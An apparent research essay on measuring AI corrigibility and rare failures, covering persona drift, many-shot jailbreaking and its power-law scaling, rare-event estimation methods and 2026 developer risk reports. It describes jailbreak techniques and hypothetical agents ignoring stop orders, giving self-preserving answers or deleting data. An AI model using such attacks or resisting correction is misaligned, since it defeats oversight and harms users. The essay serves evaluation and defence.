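Two models with identical final responses would therefore score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower. The separating paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that models have characteristic endings.

In debates between different models, each model usually moved part of the way towards its partner's region. On average, the two endpoints were 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. On a scale where 0 means staying at its own usual endpoint and 1 means reaching its partner's, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. GPT-4.1 nano took part in only one of the 17 pairings listed, so its figure is weak evidence of how it would respond to other partners. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does.

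Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's pre-release tests, gives a more striking example. Two copies of the model talked freely for 30 turns in each of 200 conversations. They nearly always turned quickly to consciousness, then to effusive gratitude, and finally to spiritual themes, with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji and blank messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that nobody had trained the model towards it. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching this state. A seven-turn test would therefore have shown the interest in consciousness but not the spiritual themes.

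The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests of alignment and corrigibility, even though the model had a task or role to perform. In one test, where the tester was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, the model began with plans for a darknet network and ended with fragments of Zen Buddhism. These results show only that a long test of corrigibility can turn into a conversation about something else, not that the model resisted correction.

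### Whether drift is an escape

Drift could be a steady movement under pressure that doesn't cross any barrier. The user's messages would push the model away from its usual persona, and it would return when the pressure stopped, as a marble in a tilted saucer rolls back to the middle when the saucer is levelled.

The double-well model can combine pressure with noise-driven escape. The left-hand low point stands for the assistant character, and pressure is a constant force F that pushes the particle to the right. At F = 0.2, the low point moves only from −1 to −0.88, but the barrier falls from 0.25 to 0.08. With noise D = 0.025, the mean escape time falls from 98,000 to about 150. Above F = 0.385, the left-hand basin disappears and the particle crosses even without noise. In both cases, if the force stops after the crossing, the particle stays on the right for a long time, whereas in a landscape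 with a single basin it would roll back.

The evidence about models favours steady pressure over a rare sequence of accidents as the cause of drift in most cases. In Lu and colleagues' data, a model's position follows the latest message closely, and their case studies show gradual drift within single conversations. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled text, or text from an unrelated session, shifted a model's manner about as much as the session's own text did. If a rare sequence of accidents had caused the shift, changing the order or the session should have mattered more.

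Evidence of a barrier is much weaker. The insider-trading character returned to the assistant's range, which suggests that the assistant is a settled state, and Lu and colleagues call it an attractor. But ordinary requests for explanations push a model towards the assistant, so the prompts may have caused the return. Capping doesn't help either, because it imposes a barrier whether or not the model already had one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that persona space contains basins corresponding to coherent characters, but in its main example the model moves steadily away from the assistant.

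There is better evidence of a second settled state. Claude reached the same spiritual state in many conversations and often stayed in it until they stopped. In free conversation, however, the model began moving towards that state almost immediately, so its starting state was not metastable. The 13% of tests that ended there despite an assigned task are the best candidates for escapes from a metastable state, because the task may have held the model in place for a while. Anthropic did not publish the turns at which those conversations changed, so we cannot tell whether the model stayed in its starting state for a long time and then left it suddenly.

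### Data that would decide

Since averages hide sudden exits, researchers would need to follow single conversations and vary one thing at a time.

| Experiment | If drift is steady movement | If drift is an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the same user messages with different random draws | Runs move together | Runs leave at widely varying turns |
| Record the position at every turn | Positions spread out continuously | Positions gather at two levels, with few in between |
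| Switch to neutral messages after the drift | The model returns promptly | Some runs stay where they are |
| Lower the sampling temperature | Little changes | The wait grows roughly exponentially |

Replaying messages is feasible. Lu and colleagues did it to test capping, and the altered replies did not badly disrupt the conversations. Choosing neutral messages is harder, because a request for help with code pulls a model towards the assistant persona and a question about its feelings pulls it away. One option is to let two copies of a model reach their usual ending, replace one copy with a different model for a few turns, and then restore the original. If the conversation returned to the usual ending, that ending would have a basin in the strict sense. Ko and Geiping compared endpoints but did not run this test.

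Researchers could also measure corrigibility itself by copying an agent's session at turns 10, 100 and 1,000, ordering each copy to stop, and recording whether it does. Ding and colleagues instead asked their copies about their preferences.

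## Many-shot pressure and what safety training changes

A language model picks up patterns from its context. If the context contains ten English words, each followed by its French translation, the model will probably translate the eleventh without being told to. Researchers call this in-context learning and each example a shot. Similarly, a model that reads enough examples of an assistant behaving badly becomes likely to do the same, even if its developers trained it not to. An attacker can supply these examples, but they can also come from the model's own output. A model stuck in a loop adds another example each time it repeats itself, and an agent that has ignored several instructions has a record of doing so in its context.

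Anil, Durmus and colleagues (*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, 2024) were the first to systematically measure how this pressure grows over hundreds of examples. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They measured harmful answers, insults to users and agreement with statements typical of traits such as psychopathy, so their results bear on corrigibility only by analogy. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for every model.

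### The power law

Let P be the probability that a model gives a particular unwanted response after n examples. Anil and colleagues found that the average of −ln P follows a power law,

C·n^(−α) + K.

C sets how strongly the model resists at the start, and the exponent α sets how fast further examples reduce that resistance. K is a floor on that resistance. If K is zero, P approaches 1 as n grows, and if K is 7, P can never exceed 0.1%. When K is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with C determining its intercept and α its slope.

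With the invented values C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, −ln P is 10 after one example, so the model gives the unwanted response about once in 22,000 attempts. After 100 examples, −ln P is 1 and the probability of that response is 37%.

The same kind of law describes how models improve at harmless tasks as they see more examples, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary of the study. This suggests that the unwanted behaviour relies on the model's ordinary ability to learn from context, which developers want to keep. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples.

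### Delay and removal

Anil and colleagues then tracked the curve through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Both raised the intercept, so that a model with no examples in its context became less likely to misbehave, but neither reduced the exponent. Training on many-shot prompts with up to ten examples gave much the same result, with the exponent largely unchanged in tests with up to 30. They write that such training can "only temporarily delay" the point at which the prompts start to work.

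The table extends the invented example. One kind of training raises C from 10 to 40 and leaves α at 0.5. Another raises C from 10 to 14.2 and lowers α from 0.5 to 0.05.

| Examples in context | Before training | After training that delays failure | After training that flattens the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.8% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 28% | 0.004% |
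| 4,000 | 85% | 53% | 0.008% |

Suppose a tester gives each trained model 10,000 prompts with ten examples each. Each model has a 97% chance of producing no failures, in which case the rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 in 10,000. That limit is correct for ten examples, but the tester would be badly wrong to conclude that training had cured the delayed model, which fails more than a quarter of the time at 1,000 examples. The flattened model would need about 10²³ examples to reach a failure rate of 37%.

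Anil and colleagues could detect the difference because they read the models' probabilities instead of waiting for failures. As the number of examples rises from one to ten, −ln P falls from 40 to 12.6 in the delayed model, but only from 14.2 to 12.7 in the flattened one.

A delay may be enough if the developer limits context length. Anil and colleagues accept this, but point out that combining many-shot prompts with another attack can lower the intercept again, undoing some of the delay. They conclude that a lasting solution must reduce the exponent or raise the floor K. None of the training they tried changed K significantly.

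### Why training can leave the slope unchanged

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation that treats the model as if it were weighing evidence about which kind of text it is reading. Suppose the odds that the text shows a badly behaved assistant start at 1 to 1,000, and each example doubles them. After ten examples the odds are about even. If training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000, reaching even odds takes about 20 examples, but each example still doubles the odds.

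Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. They found that tuning had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but had not stopped examples in the prompt from bringing it back. They do not claim to have proved that models reason this way, since other formulas fitted the data about equally well.

Two formulas that agree over the tested range could give very different forecasts of how long a delay will last. In the Bayesian example, training adds ten examples to the number required, whereas in the table above, raising C to 40 multiplies the number by 16.

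More training might remove the behaviour. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data and found that light fine-tuning mainly changed the starting odds, but enough fine-tuning also stopped the models from relearning the unwanted patterns. Larger models needed more fine-tuning for this to happen.

### Measurements since 2024

Fine-tuning has since flattened the curve in at least one model. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including ordinary chat and many-shot prompts with proper responses. The slope became much flatter and often disappeared. When the prompt contained 48 examples of insults, judge models approved of 3% to 4% of the original model's responses and 97% to 100% of the trained model's. The trained model could still learn a harmless task from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery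 think they succeeded where the earlier study failed because their training prompts came in more than one format.

Their tests, however, used no more examples than their training did, so they show that the improvement carries over to new questions, but not whether it carries over to longer prompts. On one set of harmful questions some slope remained, and they projected that failures would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. If the projection is right, the training only delayed failure on those questions, and the model's context window is long enough for that failure to occur.

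Kim and colleagues also found that failure rates do not always rise steadily as the context grows. When the instructions encouraged harmful answers, the rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A tester who stopped while the rate was falling might conclude that long contexts were safe. Harmless questions and answers, and even meaningless text, often raised the failure rate as much as harmful examples did, so some of the effect seems to come from length alone. But the researchers kept an instruction encouraging harmful answers in that experiment, so it does not show that an ordinary long conversation would have the same effect. They also counted harmful answers and did not fit a curve to probabilities, so their results complicate the power law but do not directly refute it.

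The newest models with published results are from 2024 and 2025. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests using between 32 and 256 examples. At 256, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers 10.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 12.1%, compared with 39.5% for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger models were more resistant, contrary to the trend within the Claude 2.0 family, but the three models also came from different developers with different safety training. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives Qwen's failure rate at 32 examples as 22.0% in one place and 39.5% in another.

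Chen and colleagues then added one fixed example of a refusal after the final question. The failure rate stayed below about 4% in all four models they tested this way, however many harmful examples came before. But a failure rate that stays near zero throughout a test can still rise when there are more examples. In the invented illustration, raising C to 100 with α still at 0.5 would keep the failure rate below 0.2% up to 256 examples, but it would reach 37% at 10,000. Chen and colleagues did not fit a power law, so we cannot tell from their results whether the refusal example prevents the rise or only delays it.

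Nobody appears to have published a retest of the original result on the frontier models of 2026, so people outside the companies that develop them cannot say whether current safety training changes the exponent or only the intercept.

### Driven and spontaneous escape

A spontaneous escape occurs when random kicks carry a particle over an unchanged barrier, and the wait varies widely. In a driven escape, pressure lowers the barrier until the particle has to leave, as the steady force did in the double well once it passed 0.385.

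Many-shot examples resemble a growing force, since each one pushes the model the same way, as do the messages of a user who escalates slowly. If this comparison is right, the model's behaviour should change at a fairly predictable number of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found that it does in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of personas such as a narcissist, and its answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Steering the model's activations towards or away from the persona made the switch come earlier or later. A formula based on accumulating evidence predicted the answers with a correlation of 0.98, even for steering strengths they had left out when fitting it.

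There is better evidence that something drives the model than that it crosses a barrier. Accumulating evidence can produce a sudden switch without any basins, because the probability changes fastest when the odds are near even. If the examples had moved the model into a new basin, it should have been hard to bring back, yet a single refusal was usually enough in Chen and colleagues' tests. Simple addition of evidence doesn't explain this recovery either, unless a refusal counts for far more than a harmful example, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The refusal's position also matters, since with Llama 3.1 8B the same refusal at the start of the context cut the failure rate only from 63.5% to 58.0%.

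Tests that repeat the same conditions probe spontaneous failure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, so attempts differed only in the random draw. The success rate was 100% when they searched the responses for keywords but 50% when a judge model scored them, so the measured rate also depends heavily on the method of identifying failures. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) applies a physical model of traps to repeated random attempts and finds that success does not follow one fixed power law. Tests that add more and more examples probe driven failure. A long unattended run can include both kinds of failure, because the context grows while the model keeps sampling at random.

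A good result on one kind of test does not guarantee a good result on the other. The force needed to remove a barrier depends on the steepest part of the slope, while the wait without any force depends mostly on the barrier's height. If we halve the double well's width and height, the slopes stay equally steep and it still takes a force of 0.385 to push the particle out, so a tester who only increased the pressure would find the two wells equally strong. But the barrier falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and the mean wait at D = 0.025 falls from 98,000 to about 330.

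Repeating a stop order in fresh sessions measures how often an agent fails to obey without pressure. To measure its resistance to pressure, a tester could give the order after progressively longer histories in which an agent ignored earlier stop orders. She would need to vary the length enough to estimate how steeply the failure rate rises, because if the agent stops after ten ignored orders, training may have removed the effect of the history or only delayed failure until the history is longer.

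## Estimating the escape rate without waiting for an escape

By the rule of three, a tester needs three million sessions without a failure to show that an agent ignores an order to stop in fewer than one session in a million. In the double well at D = 0.0125, the average wait for an escape is about two billion time units. Physicists and statisticians have methods for estimating such rates from events that happen more often. Researchers have only recently begun to apply these methods to language models, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

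### Raising the noise

Stronger noise shortens the mean escape time. By Arrhenius's law, a plot of the logarithm of this time against 1/D is close to a straight line, so a tester can measure two points at high noise and extend the line to low noise. Engineers do the same in accelerated testing, where they run electronic components hot enough to fail within weeks and calculate how long the components would last at normal temperature.

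In the double well, the exact mean escape time is about 730 at D = 0.05 and 2,480 at D = 0.04, so its logarithm rises by 1.225 as 1/D goes from 20 to 25. At D = 0.0125, 1/D is 80, which is 12 such steps from the first point. If the logarithm keeps rising at the same rate, the forecast is 730 · exp(12 × 1.225), or about 1.8 billion. The true value is about 2.2 billion.

A real tester would have to estimate the two means. With 100 escapes at each noise level, she would know each mean to within about 10%, but extending the line so far magnifies the errors, and her forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of five. With 10,000 escapes at each level, the forecast's typical error falls to about 18%. Those runs take 32 million time units in all, about one-seventieth of the average wait for one escape at low noise.

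Suppose the well has a second way out. Its barrier is only 0.15, but it is so narrow that the factor in front of the exponential is 1,000 times smaller. This route supplies 0.7% of escapes at D = 0.05 and 1.2% at D = 0.04, so the tester's line hardly changes, and she forecasts a wait of about 1.6 billion at D = 0.0125. At that noise level, the narrow route supplies 75% of escapes, and the true wait is about 550 million. If every route follows Arrhenius's law, an overlooked route always makes the system escape sooner than the line predicts, because routes with lower barriers supply a larger share of escapes as the noise falls.

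The obvious way to add noise to a language model is to raise the sampling temperature. If the failure is a single token, the tester can calculate its probability at any temperature from the model's scores, as Farid did for repetition loops, and doesn't need to extrapolate. If the failure takes many tokens, a high temperature also makes the model choose many unlikely words, and it may fail because its text has become incoherent. De Marzo and colleagues' work on groups of agents also suggests that temperature may not be the main source of noise.

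### Splitting a rare climb into common steps

Few runs get halfway to an escape, so splitting methods copy the ones that do and continue each copy with new random draws. The tester sets a series of levels between the settled state and the edge of the basin, estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next, and multiplies these estimates to get the overall chance of an escape.

In the double well at D = 0.025, let an attempt begin each time the particle reaches −0.8 after a visit to the low point at −1. These are the exact chances of climbing from one level to the next before falling back to −1:

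| From | To | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 8.2% |
| −0.6 | −0.4 | 5.2% |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | 8.2% |
| −0.2 | 0 (the top) | 22% |

Their product is about one in 13,000. Attempts begin every 3.9 time units on average, so the particle reaches the top about once in 51,000 time units. It falls back from there half the time, which gives a mean escape time of about 102,000, close to the 98,000 from the formula.

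If a tester starts 1,000 runs at each of the four levels, these 4,000 short runs estimate the product to within about 21%. Without splitting, there is a 74% chance that none of 4,000 attempts reaches the top, and she would need almost 300,000 attempts to match that accuracy.

The method works well here because the particle's position fully determines its chance of escaping. For a language model, the tester has to find some other measure of how close a half-written text is to failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a form of splitting from molecular simulation:

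1. Start N texts, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. At set points, pause and sort the unfinished texts into groups by their apparent closeness to failure.
3. Give every group about the same number of copies, and share the group's total weight equally among them. A rare but promising group therefore gets many copies with small weights.
4. When the texts are complete, add up the weights of those that failed.

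Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the texts are sorted. But a poor sorting rule makes individual estimates vary widely. They tested several rules on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, using an opening that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. When they sorted the texts at random, 91% of their estimates were zero, whereas about 84% would have been zero with direct sampling of the same number of texts.

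Sorting by the toxicity of the text so far also did worse than direct sampling, needing about 2.6 times as many samples. Liu and colleagues point out that a short opening usually contains nothing toxic, so its score is a poor predictor of how the story will end. When they sorted by the model's activations at first and by toxicity later, they needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. These comparisons are rough because the reference value came from about a million direct samples, which at this rate contained only about 13 toxic stories, leaving it uncertain by more than a quarter. Liu and colleagues also tested larger models, but the main results for Llama 3.1 8B concern harmful answers with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which direct sampling can measure fairly easily.

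For the three-state agent, a tester could copy every run in which the agent becomes strained, but many failures have no such intermediate stage. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a combination of commands that deletes important data. The outcome is yes or no, and a session in which the agent has deleted nothing may look the same whether or not a deletion is close. The ideal measure of closeness would be the probability that the session will end in failure, given everything so far. At the start of the session, though, that probability is what the tester is trying to estimate. She could train another model to estimate it, but she would need examples of the failure, which are too rare to collect.

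### Forecasting from near-failures

Two queries may both receive safe answers even though one had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in probability to predict failures that did not occur in testing. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they forecast how the highest p grows with the number of queries.

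The method first estimates p for every test query and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. A straight line through these points, extended to a share of one in n, forecasts the highest score among n queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, justifies using a straight line. For a broad class of distributions, known as the Gumbel class, such a plot becomes straight far enough into the tail.

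Suppose that the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of one in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the straight-line trend continues, −ln p falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast elicitation probability for the top query is therefore 0.56% among 10,000 queries, 2.1% among 100,000 and 5.4% among a million.

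Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 90,000. Most of their misuse experiments concerned instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed from a model's scores without sampling. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time.

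Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

One of their experiments comes closer to corrigibility than most of the evidence on language models. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, copying itself elsewhere and self-preservation. One question was whether to carry out changes that would temporarily shut it down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average across all the questions. They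 were off by 0.14 when no prompt in the smaller test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. As Jones and colleagues note, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

The fit relies on the ten highest-scoring queries, so it can miss a kind of query rarer than any in the test. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a group that almost always causes a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none from that group. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them doesn't account for the rare group. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test, but people trying to break the model have no reason to draw their queries from that distribution.

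### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its highest-scoring token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

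Their cheaper method is importance sampling. They steer the model's activations to produce a less safe version, sample from that version and then correct for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) the probability that the steered version does. Each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, and the estimate is the average over all k samples:

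(1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if a judge model calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that steering made 100 times more likely therefore counts as a hundredth of a failure. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but also more that the original model would hardly ever write, and the weights become too uneven for a reliable average. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a suitable strength, and also tried blending the steered version with the original or switching back to the original partway through an answer.

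They matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough when the probability of a harmful answer was near one in 10,000. But each direct estimate used only 10,000 samples, which at that probability would contain about one harmful answer. Even at one in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for a direct estimate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answers, so it does not check the smallest estimates.

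For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated risk for the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion. An innocent-looking rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Rewording often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for a single wording does not reliably predict the risk when many people ask the same thing in different ways.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But the rewordings came from only 309 questions, 25 for each. If they split the rewordings at random, as they describe, almost every query in the 70% was a new wording of a question that also appeared in the 30%.

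Yang and colleagues went further and trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They tested GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, mostly on a harmless event, the appearance of a chosen token in up to 50 tokens of text. For such events, they could calculate accurate reference values from the models' next-token probabilities, even when the event was as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates made from 128 samples after training were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Even counting the training, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for token events this rare.

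The saving shrank when an event could happen in more ways. It was at most 35-fold when three chosen tokens had to appear in a given order, and at most 11-fold when they could appear in any order. The trained copy has to produce every order, but training tends to favour the easiest. Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which explores possible texts by making small changes guided by a score. It found no token events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the difficulty of reaching isolated groups of texts through small changes.

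Forecasting from near-failures and importance sampling extend a test to more queries or rarer answers, but not to longer runs. Suppose again that an agent's hazard is zero for its first 50 turns. Its elicitation probability is then zero on every 20-turn test, and no line fitted to those results can predict what happens at turn 51. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that answer without reasoning first. They suggest covering conversations by adding a simulated user, but the weight p(x)/q(x) is the product of a ratio for every token the model writes. If each ratio were 1.01, the weight would reach about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens.

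### Warning signs before an escape

A developer could also monitor an agent for signs that its escape rate is rising. The best-known sign is critical slowing down. As pressure makes a basin shallower, the ground at the bottom usually flattens, so the system takes longer to recover from small pushes. In the double well, a constant force F towards the other side has this effect:

| Force F | Relaxation time | Barrier |
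|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.082 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.025 |
| 0.38 | 5.3 | 0.0003 |

An observer can notice the change without pushing the particle, because slower recovery also makes the particle wander further from the low point and makes each position more like the one before. A tester might count how many turns an agent takes to return to its usual manner after a hostile message, and see whether the number grows during a long session.

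Recovery can slow only slightly even when escape has become much more likely. The force of 0.2 that cut the mean escape time from 98,000 to about 150 at D = 0.025 raises the relaxation time only from 0.5 to 0.76. Noise usually carries the particle out long before recovery becomes very slow.

If noise alone drives the system out of an unchanged basin, its recovery does not slow beforehand. The particle in the undisturbed double well recovers as fast just before it escapes as it did 98,000 time units earlier. In 2010 the climate scientists Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen looked for growing variation and slower recovery in an ice-core record of Greenland's abrupt warmings during the last ice age. They did not find the pattern that a disappearing basin would produce, and concluded that noise had probably caused the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict.

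The unusual states that an agent passes through before escaping are also poor warnings, because it usually returns from them without escaping. An alarm that went off each time the three-state agent became strained would precede every escape, but it would be false 500 times out of 501.

The main claim of early warning in conversations comes from a survival study by Li and colleagues, which counted a model's first wrong answer under pressure as a failure. Their monitor calculates the chance of failure within the next two turns and raises an alert when that chance exceeds a threshold. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alert in 19% of those that lasted all eight rounds without a failure. For a simpler monitor that used only changes in the meaning of the messages, the figures were 62% and 32%.

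These figures come from a test set in which 63% of conversations failed, so most alerts were correct. If only 1% of conversations failed and the monitor performed equally well, about one alert in 26 would be correct. The monitor's inputs include the subject, the difficulty of the question, the identity of the model and changes in the user's messages. It therefore mostly detects hard questions and rising pressure, and does not measure how quickly the model recovers. That may be enough when users push a model into failure, but there is little reason to expect it to warn of a spontaneous failure. Li and colleagues tested the monitor only on past conversations, without using its alerts to intervene.

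### Failures by another route

All these methods rely on the important failures arising by a route the method can detect. Suppose an agent sometimes argues before it refuses to stop, but also ignores orders whenever compaction deletes the rule that tells it to obey. A higher temperature might produce more arguments but wouldn't change how compaction works. If the tester copies the sessions with the most arguing, she may never copy one that is about to lose the rule. A version of the agent steered towards defiance would refuse more often, but with the rule still in its context. The agent would recover from arguments as quickly as before until compaction removed the rule.

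The usual checks on an estimate may not reveal that the sampling has missed a type of failure. In importance sampling, testers calculate an effective sample size from how evenly the weights are spread. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high even when whole groups of failures are missing, because failures that never appear in the sample have no weights to include in the calculation. Testers could therefore have a precise estimate of how often the agent argues and then refuses, but no estimate of how often it loses the rule.

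## What an evaluation may claim about corrigibility

Suppose a tester runs an agent in 30,000 sessions of 500 turns. In each session she picks a turn at random and orders the agent to stop, and it always stops. She has also tried her grader on planted refusals, and it caught 90% of them, so her clean record is worth about 27,000 perfectly graded sessions. By the rule of three, she can write:

> With 95% confidence, this agent ignores fewer than one stop order in 9,000. The bound applies to orders given at a random turn of a 500-turn session that starts with empty notes, on tasks drawn at random from last month's customer requests, with the current weights, instructions and tools.

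She can turn this into a limit on the escape rate λ if she also assumes that the hazard is constant and that an escaped agent stays escaped. An order at a random turn comes 250 turns into a session on average, so the probability that the agent has already escaped is about 250λ. The limit on λ is then about one in 2.25 million per turn.

An average over all turns hides a hazard that rises late in a session. Only about 3,000 of the orders came in the last 50 turns, and for those the limit is one in 900. A customer who mostly needs to stop the agent near the end of a job should use the one-in-900 limit.

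The claim "the model is robustly corrigible" specifies no conditions, period or probability. A customer who plans sessions of 2,000 turns can see that the tester's narrower claim does not cover them, but she can't tell whether this one does. If the agent then refuses an order, its developer can reply that "robustly" never meant "always". Engineers in other industries already have to name the conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context".

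### What developers wrote in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and, in the model's *System Card* (2026), rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". This rating covers much more than corrigibility and also depends on how much harm could follow, so a model that sometimes resisted correction could still receive it if other safeguards were strong enough. Three weeks earlier, in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The company evidently revises the rating in response to new evidence, but readers can't tell from "low" how often anything goes wrong.

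Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. It also reports that the model was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits set for it. These claims are comparative, and they do not establish how often the model fails. Anthropic had extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but said that the testing "still has limits".

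According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outsider's summary, Anthropic runs 2,300 audit sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model plays the investigator and another judges what the tested model does. If some kind of failure never appeared, the rule of three would put its rate below 1.3 in 1,000 sessions. If two sessions from the same scenario always ended alike, the limit would be 2.6 in 1,000. And if only 100 of the scenarios contained an order to stop, the limit on ignoring such orders would be 3%. All three limits apply to sessions based on scenarios like those Anthropic's staff wrote, which may be harsher than ordinary use. The audit scores about 30 kinds of behaviour, so it is better suited to searching widely for problems than to setting a tight limit on the rate of any one.

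Anthropic also relies on evidence other than tests. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". The company bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Littlewood and Strigini judged a similar mixture of evidence too weak for the most demanding software. Among other limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make earlier models a poor guide, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

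Outsiders have checked only parts of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the report's misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 before release, but it examined the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess alignment. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, which critiques an earlier card, points out that Anthropic's automated evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they assess. The evaluators may therefore share the model's assumptions, in which case agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. By November Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Mythos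 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that its misalignment risk was still low, but complained that judgements about small changes in risk were "ultimately" a matter of "vibes".

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model.

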